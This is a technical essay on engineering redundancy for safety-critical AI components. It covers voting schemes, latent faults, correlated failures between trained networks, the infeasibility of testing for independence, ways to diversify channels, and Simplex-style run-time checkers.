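Under 1-of-2 voting, the system misses only if both channels miss, which has probability m², and acts falsely if either channel does. Under 2-of-2 voting, it misses if either channel misses and acts falsely only if both do. Under 2-of-3 voting, the system is wrong if at least two channels are wrong. For misses, the probability is 3m²(1 − m) for exactly two channels plus m³ for all three, or 3m² − 2m³ in total. With m = 1% and f = 2%, the results are as follows.

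| Voting | Miss formula | Misses | False-action formula | False actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | m | 1% | f | 2% |
| 1-of-2 | m² | 0.01% | 2f − f² | 3.96% |
| 2-of-2 | 2m − m² | 1.99% | f² | 0.04% |
| 2-of-3 | 3m² − 2m³ | about 0.03% | 3f² − 2f³ | about 0.12% |

The two percentages apply to different occasions, so comparing them directly is misleading. Suppose the diagnostic alarm makes 1,000 assessments a day and ten of them concern patients who need help. A single channel would miss a patient every ten days and raise about 20 false alarms a day. With 1-of-2 voting, the alarm would miss a patient about once in three years but raise 39 false alarms a day. With 2-of-2 voting, false alarms would fall to about one every two or three days, but the alarm would miss a patient every five days. With 2-of-3 voting, it would miss about one patient a year and raise just over one false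 alarm a day.

This explains why 2-of-3 voting is popular. Werling and colleagues note that when the system brakes for pedestrians, a single false detection can cause neither a missed reaction nor a false one. Five channels with a majority of three would cut misses further, to about 0.001%, if the channels were independent. Flad and colleagues consider the practical gain from more than three channels small relative to the added cost and complexity. They also warn that a single voter can bring down the whole system unless it checks itself or has a duplicate.

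The safer redundant arrangement depends on the action. Voting 2-of-2 is the cautious choice for a command to release a large dose of a drug, but for an alarm it nearly doubles the number of missed patients. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) suggests 1-of-n arrangements for non-critical systems that must keep basic functions going, and 2-of-2 or 2-of-3 for safety-critical ones, but this is too simple as a rule because it doesn't account for the action.

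The notation can also mislead because the same arrangement can have two names. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) uses "2-of-2" for a pair that runs only while both channels agree, and notes that IEC 61508 calls this arrangement 1oo2. The first name counts the channels needed to let the machine run, while the second counts the channels needed to stop it. A specification should therefore name the action that the channels vote on.

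Channels seldom have equal miss rates. If their miss probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the 2-of-3 voter misses with probability p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃. Werling and colleagues work through an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar that missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. A sensor with no misses so far may still miss the next pedestrian, so they use 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 as the probabilities. The voter then misses with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Developers who tested the complete system as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops in a row to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data. The smaller data requirement depends on the sensors missing pedestrians independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles, but a van can hide a pedestrian from all three.

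To measure m and f, developers need to know the right decision in each case. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) scores a vehicle checker's decisions to allow or intervene by whether continuing would have violated a preset safety condition. A recording alone may not show this, because an intervention would have changed what happened next. The paper cites work that addresses this problem by replaying simulated drives with the checker switched on.

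### When two correct outputs differ

A voter has to tell whether two channels agree. This is simple in conventional redundant computers, because identical programs with identical inputs should produce identical bits, so any difference indicates a fault. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* points out that this scheme does not suit AI functions such as camera-based object detection, because their correct outputs can vary. One detector may place a pedestrian 12.1 metres ahead with a confidence of 0.91, and another may place the same pedestrian at 12.3 metres with a confidence of 0.88. Both are right, but a bit-by-bit comparison would report a fault, probably on nearly every image.

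The paper attributes this to such functions being intrinsically stochastic, though Doran and Reif's networks were not stochastic. Bit-by-bit comparison still catches random faults when two copies of one network receive the same data and run on the same kind of hardware. It stops working when the channels are diverse, meaning that they differ in training, sensors or timing.

The voter then has to compare what the outputs mean. For detections, it can match each object in one list with an object in the other and check that the types agree and the positions are close enough. Closeness is often measured by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Someone has to set the tolerance, and tightening it causes more needless stops while loosening it lets more real errors through. It helps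 to ask whether a difference would change what the machine does, since 20 centimetres rarely matters at 12 metres but may matter at half a metre.

Plans are harder to compare than detections. If one planner steers to the left of a parked van and another to the right, both plans may be safe, but their average leads straight into the van. The voter therefore has to choose one complete plan. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) proposes a design called Daruma that scores each driving channel for safety, using measures such as the predicted probability of a collision. The car can continue automated driving when its channels "differ in a safe way", and a channel gets time to correct a temporary error. However, the predictions can only include objects that some channel has detected, so a pedestrian whom every channel misses would not lower any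 score.

*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy* also proposes making redundant channels from one model by altering its input slightly, for example with random noise, and comparing the results by meaning. According to the paper, this should handle some of the model's own inaccuracies as well as hardware faults, without special hardware. It could plausibly correct borderline errors, as rotation did for Doran and Reif's misread digits, but noise will not help a model recognise a kind of object it never learned.

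### Backups that have already failed

A standby helps only if it works when the main channel fails. A cold standby can break months earlier without anyone noticing. So can the parts of a hot standby that the system uses only after switching over to it, such as its link to the brakes.

Suppose a standby fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT. A failure comes on average halfway through the interval, leaving the standby out of action for the remaining T/2 hours. Its average unavailability, the fraction of time it would not work if needed, is therefore about λT/2.

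At 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, or about one every eleven years, the formula gives 0.5% with a test every 1,000 hours and 5% with a test every 10,000 hours. In the second case, the backup would not work in one of every twenty main-channel failures. The formula is an approximation for small λT, and the exact figure for the longer interval is about 4.8%.

The formula also holds only if the test finds every fault. Suppose the 1,000-hour test finds only 90% of them, and nobody replaces the standby during a ten-year life. The detectable faults contribute 0.45%. The others occur at 10⁻⁶ an hour but stay hidden for the rest of the ten years, so they contribute about 4.4% on average. A test that switches on the standby but never lets it control anything may miss such faults.

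Latent faults also affect voting. If one channel in a 2-of-3 arrangement sticks at "no action", the system responds only when both of the others call for action. The arrangement is then effectively 2-of-2, and at the rates used above, misses rise from 0.03% to 1.99%, about twice the rate for a single channel. If the channel sticks at "act" instead, the arrangement becomes 1-of-2 and false actions rise to 3.96%. The voter should therefore report disagreements as well as resolve them, because a channel that is repeatedly outvoted has probably failed.

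A hot standby makes many of these faults visible because the system can continuously compare its outputs with the main channel's, but it uses more power and wears faster than a cold one. The choice between hot and cold also depends on the time available. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki describe an earlier design tool, AutoFOCUS3, that chooses between them based on how long the system can tolerate a fault and how long the standby takes to recover the function.

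### Values estimated from other sensors

Sometimes existing sensors can replace a missing one, which engineers call analytical redundancy. When a car turns left, its right wheels travel faster than its left wheels, so its computer can estimate how quickly the car is turning by dividing the difference in speed by the distance between the left and right wheels. A difference of 0.3 metres a second across 1.5 metres gives 0.2 radians a second, or about 11 degrees a second.

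Bosch's July 2026 white paper *Virtual Redundancy* proposes using AI models for such estimates so that carmakers can leave out some duplicate sensors, controllers and wiring. Bosch claims this can reduce safety-related hardware overhead by up to 30%, but it sells into this market and gives no calculation for the figure, which is best treated as an upper limit under favourable conditions. Ferreira and Fallahi's best design rearranged and combined hardware in their invented car, reducing the car's modelled lifecycle cost by 5.55%. The two percentages measure different things, but the smaller one is a reason for some caution about large savings.

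An estimated value is less independent than a second sensor. If a wheel-speed sensor breaks, the car loses both the wheel speed and the turning estimate. On ice the wheels slip, so the estimate is worst when stability control most needs it. Bosch acknowledges part of this problem and calls for an independent monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and switches to a conventional estimator or a degraded mode. The carmaker must also build and verify the monitor and the fallback, which reduces the saving.

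Another option is to replace an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value, for example by assuming that the road is slippery. Fenn and colleagues object that this relies on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, and a model can be wrong with high confidence. They also point out that not every quantity has a safe worst-case value. It is easy to name one for road grip, but a car that always assumed a child was behind the parked van could hardly drive down a residential street.

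### Where the parts run

The processors that an AI component and its checker run on determine what the checker covers, but a drawing of the arrangement does not show them. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's SafeDSE program chooses an arrangement for each function, assigns every part to a processor core, schedules the work and selects the hardware in a single search for the lowest cost.

A checker that uses a different algorithm from the software it checks covers systematic faults. Running it on a different core also covers random hardware faults, because the checker can still work when the software's core breaks. If they share a core, one hardware fault can disable both. The two designs have the same parts and connections and differ only in where the checker runs. By the same logic, a checker on an AI model's own processor could reject a bad output while the hardware is healthy, but a designer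 could not count on it once the processor overheats.

Putting redundant parts on different cores may not separate them enough. Cores on one card share power and a clock, so SafeDSE's rules for functions at SIL 3 and above require redundant parts to be on different cards to cover hardware faults. Two copies of a program must run on different types of core to cover systematic faults. This protects only against flaws in a processor type and its programming tools, and SafeDSE does not address flaws in the program's design.

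Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki tested the method on nine benchmark instances. Eight are versions of one speech-processing program with different hardware and fault assumptions, and the ninth is an image filter. In one version, where the strictest safety requirement was SIL 2, the cheapest design needed three cores to cover random faults but only two to cover systematic faults.

The researchers compared the joint search with rules that fix the arrangement first and assign processors afterwards, such as choosing the fewest parts or the least added cost. Each rule sometimes failed to find a workable design or found a more expensive one than the joint search did. The joint search could not do worse, because each rule was the same search with extra restrictions. With tight timing, two of the rules failed on six of the nine instances because they chose a 2-of-2 pair for a SIL 3 function. The function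 then had to wait for a complete second copy in every round, so a round of the speech program took at least 340 time units, while a design with a lighter checker needed 235. When the researchers allowed two rounds instead of one for the reaction to a fault, every rule found a workable design. The time available to reach a safe state can therefore determine which arrangements are possible.

SafeDSE also writes a safety argument for the design it selects, structured as a tree whose leaves are claims that need evidence. A separate verifier re-checks the design, and the argument cites its records. These checks supported 16 of 31 leaves (52%) in an argument about random faults, 19 of 39 (49%) when systematic faults were included, and 33 of 53 (62%) for a design with three diverse versions. The supported claims concern placement, integrity levels, isolation and timing. Engineers still have to show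 that the checker detects the faults that matter, that common causes are under control, and that the system reaches its safe state in time. For a trained model, the detection claim is probably the hardest to support, and the percentages do not account for how hard each claim is.

The timings for the speech program are placeholders. SafeDSE does not compute failure probabilities or model latent faults or degraded modes. A designer would have to add the voting and λT/2 calculations separately.

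The researchers also tested the verifier on 421 deliberately corrupted designs. Its first version accepted 230 of them, and SafeDSE wrote a safety argument for each of those. That version took execution times, schedules and costs from the designs it was supposed to check. The current version recalculates these values and rejected all 421 designs.

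## Calculating what a second AI channel adds

The voting calculations in the previous section multiplied the channels' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the channels fail independently. Two networks trained to do the same job rarely fail independently. To calculate what the second one adds, a designer also needs the correlation between their failures, ρ, which is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the two channels always fail together.

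### The joint failure probability

Suppose a car uses 1-of-2 voting and brakes if either of two pedestrian detectors calls for it. If each detector misses with probability p and the misses are independent, both miss with probability p². The covariance of the two failures is the difference between the real probability and that product, P(both) − p². Dividing it by p(1 − p), the variance of a single channel's failures, gives ρ. Rearranging gives the joint failure probability:

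P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation works because 1 − p is almost 1 for any channel good enough to use. With p = 0.001, two independent channels both fail once in a million inputs. If their failures are correlated at ρ = 0.6, both fail about 600 times in a million, so the second channel removes only 40% of a single channel's failures.

| ρ | Joint failures per million inputs | Failures the second channel removes |
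|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 89.9% |
| 0.25 | 251 | 74.9% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 40% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% |

For small p, ρ is roughly the share of one channel's failures that the other channel repeats. Improving both channels therefore helps less when their failures are correlated. Cutting p to a tenth cuts joint failures to a hundredth if the channels are independent, but only to about a tenth at ρ = 0.6. Correlation also weakens majority voting. If every pair among three such channels has a correlation of 0.6, a 2-of-3 vote fails on at least 600 inputs in a million, compared with 3 under independence.

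When the channels have different failure rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), and ρ is harder to interpret. For example, the published rates for the digit readers that Doran and Reif tested imply that the two similar networks were both wrong on 27 images, including the 24 on which they gave the same wrong digit, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.67. With the much weaker partner, ρ drops to about 0.30, but both networks were still wrong on 24 images. The correlation fell mainly because the weak network added many errors of its own, which does not improve safety. For unequal channels, it is better to compare how often both fail.

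### Why separately built channels fail together

A small share of inputs that are hard for every channel is enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 wears dark clothes on an unlit road, and two detectors each miss half of these people, independently of each other, but detect everyone else. Each detector then has a miss rate of 0.001. Both miss a quarter of the dark-clothed pedestrians, or one pedestrian in 2,000, so ρ is about 0.5, even though the detectors have nothing in common except that the same people are hard for both to detect.

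In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a model of software failures, which *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains in detail. If a very large number of teams each wrote a program to the same specification, the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), would be the proportion of those programs that failed on it. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure probability of a randomly chosen program.

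Two independently developed programs both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)². The joint failure probability is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both) = p² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative, so under this model the two programs are at least as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. The probabilities are equal only if every input is equally hard. When the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which raises the chance that the second will fail too.

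Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99% of use and is easy for all the programs. A randomly chosen program has a 10% to 70% chance of failing on each of the others, and its overall probability of failure is 0.0058. Two programs chosen independently both fail with probability 0.0037. If their failures were independent, that probability would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336. Adding the second program removes about a third of the failures, and ρ is about 0.64.

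Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989 to cover teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the joint failure probability becomes:

P(both) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. An example might be a camera that performs poorly only in darkness and a heat sensor that performs poorly only on hot afternoons. The possible gain is small, though. At p = 0.001, the product is one joint failure per million inputs, so a negative covariance can remove at most that one failure, while a positive covariance can add nearly a thousand. Littlewood and colleagues also see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They do expect different methods to have somewhat different difficulty functions, which makes the original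 model the pessimistic extreme.

Both models describe averages over programs that teams might have written, and nobody can measure θ for a new project without building many versions. Most of the later models are also restrictive because they suit versions that teams develop in rigorous isolation, which is unusual in industry (Salako and Strigini, 2013, *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*). However, trained networks fit the idea of a population of programs fairly well. Training one architecture on one dataset from different random starting points resembles drawing programs from a single population, while changing the dataset or the sensor resembles changing the development method.

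### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence comes from conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared them with a trusted reference program.

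Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

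The shared faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity in the specification caused any of the common faults. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

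The benefit of adding a second program varied enormously from pair to pair. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20, from the other university, failed on every one of those cases, so pairing them would have removed none of program 8's failures. Program 12, also from the other university, failed on only one of the 323, so pairing it with program 8 would have removed the other 322. A designer who knew only that separate teams had written the programs could not have predicted which pairing would help.

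The programs were small, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments also found dependent failures. In the most recent replication, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from five vendors. According to Shape of Code, the agents produced 23 versions in each of three programming languages, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test.

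| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust they did so about 70 times as often as they would have if failures were independent, a much larger excess than the students' programs showed. The counts were almost identical in three languages, which suggests that the same few inputs caused failures in all three, though the counts alone cannot confirm this.

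### The beta factor for hardware

Engineers who calculate the reliability of redundant hardware usually use a simpler number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a channel's failures that are common-cause failures. The joint failure probability is then about βp + ((1 − β)p)², almost the same formula as before with β in place of ρ. The earlier example of two ASIL B channels, in which one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, used a beta factor of 1%.

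IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score factors such as the channels' physical separation, differences in their technology and their protection against heat and moisture, and β normally falls between 0.5% and 10%. The scores reflect experience with electronics, sensors and valves. They are a poor guide to trained networks, because moving a processor to another cabinet does not help its network detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. At p = 0.001, a beta factor of 5% gives about 51 joint failures in a million, while a correlation of 0.6 gives 600. A designer who took β from the hardware checklist could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 12.

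### Correlations between trained networks

In 2021, a correlation of 0.6 was realistic for small image classifiers. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and vehicles. They varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the method for setting initial parameters.

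| Training data | ρ, letters | Accuracy, letters | ρ, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Training the networks on separate data clearly lowered the correlation, while using a different architecture or starting method changed it by about 0.01 at most. But the networks trained on separate data were also less accurate, which by the formula cancels the benefit. Both networks would be wrong on about 6.5% of letters whether or not they shared training data. For photographs, separate data would raise the rate at which both are wrong from about 22% to 26%. A lower correlation ρ is therefore a weak reason to prefer one pair over another unless the error rate p stays the same.

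Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. In the least certain group, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most certain group, it was 0.99 or 1, so practically every error was shared. Disagreement between channels is therefore unlikely to expose confident mistakes. Some of those shared errors may be wrong labels in the test data, which would make two good networks both appear to fail.

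Research from 2025 and 2026 finds shared errors in language models too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models with a similar size, the same developer or the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so improving accuracy does not seem to make models more independent. Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

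*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is very small and one of the comparisons was not statistically significant, but the paper reasonably warns that agreement across developers is not evidence of correctness.

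The highest figures come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures should not go into the formula as ρ. The paper measures an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said something close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake. The paper also acknowledges that some of the models may have seen answers during training.

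Newer and much larger models from different developers still do not make independent errors. However, the language-model studies mostly measure whether models give the same wrong answers, and none of them reports a value of ρ for a pedestrian detector or a program that reads scans, so a designer has to measure it for the actual pair. Until then, 0.6 is a more defensible starting assumption than zero for two networks that use the same sensor.

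### How much testing a second channel saves

A second reason for developers to want independent channels is that they would make safety much easier to demonstrate. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much easier, starting from the 2019 death rate in German traffic of about one death for every 250 million kilometres driven.

In their best case, automated driving has to be ten times as safe as that, and perception failures may account for half of the remaining risk. That allows one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need about three times that distance without such a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. One labelled image every ten metres over 15 billion kilometres makes 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them at five minutes each on the German minimum wage would cost about €1.16 trillion, or a third of Germany's economic output that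 year.

If two channels are independent and only their joint failure is dangerous, each can fail at the square root of the permitted rate, or about once in 70,000 kilometres. Testing both then takes about 52 million images, which would cost around €40 million at the same price. This image count treats each kilometre as one trial. If each image counted as a trial, the same formula would give about 5 million, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

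Even a weak correlation removes most of this saving. The figures below use the same best-case assumptions. The last row applies the formula to a correlation similar to those between the small classifiers.

| What testers rely on | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| Direct test of the whole system | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million |
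| Two channels with ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Two channels with ρ = 0.6 | about 2.2 trillion |

At ρ = 0.6, testing the channels separately takes more images than testing the whole system, because each channel needs its own test set and a stricter confidence level. If both channels could share one test set, the number would fall to about 1.1 trillion images, which would still not help much.

Proving that ρ is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To get close to the 52 million figure, ρ would have to be no larger than p, the failure probability of a single channel, which is about 0.000014 per kilometre. The random error in a measured correlation is roughly 1/√N after N trials, so bringing it below p takes about 1/p² trials. Testing the system directly takes a similar number, because its permitted failure rate is p². Butler and Finelli reached a similar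 conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that, at the extreme reliabilities life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, and they considered the subjective arguments for it too weak to replace experiments.

More modest claims are testable. A designer can show with 95% confidence that the second channel repeats fewer than 1% of the main channel's failures if it repeats none of 300 such failures in a test. With p = 0.001, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 labelled images, which a large developer can afford. With p at one in a million, it takes 300 million. If the second channel repeats 50 of 200 failures, the calculation should use the upper confidence limit of about 30% rather than the measured 25%. Test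 conditions also matter, because a pair that does well in daylight may still have a much higher joint failure rate at night.

### Ways to make the channels differ

The difficulty models imply that a difference between channels is useful only if it changes which inputs are hard. The common ways to diversify channels differ greatly in how well they do this.

The case for a second channel is strongest when it uses a different sensor, because an input that is hard for one sensor may be easy for another. A pedestrian who is almost invisible to a camera at night may reflect a lidar beam well. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation was about 0.25, the lowest they found without deliberately penalising shared errors. The networks were right 75% of the time on average, but at least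 one of the five was right on 97% of the digits. When five networks saw the same image of a letter, each was right 91% of the time, and at least one was right on 96% of the letters. Five viewpoints therefore cut the failures by almost nine-tenths, compared with about half for five networks with the same view, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

Different views of a digit only approximate different sensors. Camera, lidar and radar differ more in their physics, which should lower the correlation further, except for people hidden from all three. Littlewood and colleagues say that using different sensors protects mainly against physical failures of the sensors. Developers can still make the same mistakes in the processing behind each one, so a claim of low correlation needs its own evidence. The disagreement over camera-only cars is partly about whether the gain from another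 sensor justifies its price.

Training the networks on separate data has a smaller effect and uses up scarce data. Doran and Reif split 60,000 training images between two identical networks and added their outputs together. The pair read 99.57% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images, so the split brought no gain. Separate data makes more sense when a developer can collect a second dataset from other cities or hospitals, because each network then keeps a full-sized set. Even then, both sets may lack the same rare cases.

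Developers can also train networks to avoid each other's mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty for giving the same wrong answer as the other network. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. The mild penalty seems worth trying because it needs no extra hardware, but it added nothing when the networks already had different views.

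Using a different architecture or algorithm is probably the easiest change, but often the least useful. It barely affected the correlation in the 2021 experiments. Two network designs trained on the same pictures tend to make errors on the same pictures. The result might differ for methods that have little in common, such as a neural network and a geometric calculation on lidar points.

Giving the second channel a different task is more promising in principle. One channel might classify road users while the other only checks whether the space ahead is empty, so an unfamiliar wheelchair would not necessarily confuse both. There is little evidence for this approach. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov describe a related experiment on a model car in *Mitigating potential deviations*. One network classified the track as straight or curved, then passed control to a specialist for that type of track.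 The car steered significantly better than with a single network, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. Because this design divides the work rather than duplicating it, an error at the first step can spoil the result.

Separate teams offer less protection than people expect. Knight and Leveson used programmers from two universities, but their programs still shared faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not reduce such faults much either. Separation can also restrict communication that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited this communication between software and system engineers.

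| What differs | Effect on shared errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or viewpoint | ρ of about 0.25 in a toy experiment; no figure for road sensors | Hardware; each view may contain less information |
| Training data | ρ down from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters | Accuracy down 1.5 points for letters and 6 for photographs |
| Penalty for shared errors | ρ down to about 0.5 with a mild penalty, below 0.3 with a strong one | Slight loss of individual accuracy when mild, about 19 points when strong |
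| Architecture or algorithm | Almost none between similar networks | Low, if both designs suit the task |
| Task | Plausible but unmeasured | The second channel may support only part of the function |
| Team | Faults still shared across universities and AI vendors | Development repeated; less communication |

Choosing methods that differ more can mean accepting less accurate ones. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if method B is very different from a good method A but unreliable, the pair AB can be worse than two versions built with A. Two methods that are each slightly worse than A and B can even make the best pair, if the inputs that are difficult for one differ enough from those that are difficult for the other. The same researchers describe cases in which using more methods makes a 2-of-3 majority-voting system less reliable. A designer should therefore compare candidate pairs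 on the same inputs, with the decision rule that the machine will use.

Retraining a channel also invalidates the measurement. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* describes a network that sorts computer traffic into harmless sessions and attacks. Further training raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99% on about 170,000 test sessions, but the network then misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. If a camera network catches a kind of obstacle that the lidar channel misses, retraining the camera network could remove that protection even if its average accuracy improved. Developers therefore need to recount the joint failures after each update.

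### Whether a correlated channel is worth having

A second channel can greatly improve safety even when its failures are correlated with the first's. At a correlation of 0.6, it reduces missed pedestrians by 40%, and at 0.25 by three-quarters. However, multiplying the two channels' failure rates would understate how often both fail together. At a correlation of 0.6, the product gives one failure in a million, 600 times lower than the rate calculated with the correlation included.

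The old software experiments support the same view. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, but in their experiment three programs with a majority vote were still on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Littlewood and colleagues cite another experiment in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* puts the average gain from a diverse pair of conventional programs at one or two orders of magnitude. Averages hide bad cases, though, and some of Knight and Leveson's three-program systems from 1986 were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

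A stronger objection is that a developer could get the same 40% reduction in failures by improving one channel from 0.001 to 0.0006, which might be cheaper than adding a second network with its own processor and test programme. But each further improvement to a single channel usually costs more than the one before, so either option could be cheaper. The second channel also gives some protection if the first is much worse than its tests suggested, which has some value even when nobody can quantify it. If both networks rely on one camera, the money may well be better spent on a better network or another sensor.

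False alarms also count in the comparison, and here correlation helps slightly because some of them coincide. In the earlier voting example, the rate of false actions under 1-of-2 voting would fall from 3.96% to about 2.8% at ρ = 0.6.

A developer can also use a second channel without claiming numerical credit for it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus put diverse software into the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but their certification did not depend on it. Airbus had to show by other means that the software was good enough, and the diversity was an additional reason for confidence.

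## Guarding an AI component with a simpler checker

Two networks that detect pedestrians often miss the same ones. A checker can avoid part of this problem because its task is easier than driving well. It only has to recognise when the AI's next action would remove the last chance of preventing harm. A backup controller then has to take over and prevent that harm.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It belongs to a wider family that engineers call run-time assurance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that a learned component in an aircraft may always behave unexpectedly, but a checker and a safe alternative can stop this from affecting the flight. Engineers can verify the arrangement around the AI even if they cannot verify the AI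 itself.

### One control cycle

A control cycle is the fraction of a second in which a computer reads its sensors and issues one command. In a Simplex car, each cycle has four steps.

1. The AI proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. The checker predicts where that action would leave the car at the next cycle.
3. The checker tests whether the backup controller could still keep the car safe from there.
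4. If it could, the action goes to the steering and brakes. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The third step needs a precise definition of "could still keep the car safe". In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) call a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule. The recoverable set is a smaller set of admissible states within which the backup controller can guarantee to keep the system from then on. If a car is travelling at 15 metres a second and is five metres behind a parked van, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable.

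The backup controller does not have to do the AI's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. In Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The backup cannot fly a mission, but engineers can study its one manoeuvre far more thoroughly than everything a pilot or an AI might do.

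A more capable backup gives the AI more freedom, because it can recover from more states. Mehmood and colleagues therefore design theirs to move towards safer states as fast as possible. The AI's freedom also depends on how much engineers can prove about the backup, because the checker has to intervene at the edge of the region where the backup is proven to work, even if it would work far beyond it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that postpone some of the proof until the machine is running. One kind tests whole sequences of commands before using them and returns to a stored safe sequence if the test does not finish in time.

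All of this assumes that the checker and the backup run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the checker or the backup, the protection is lost.
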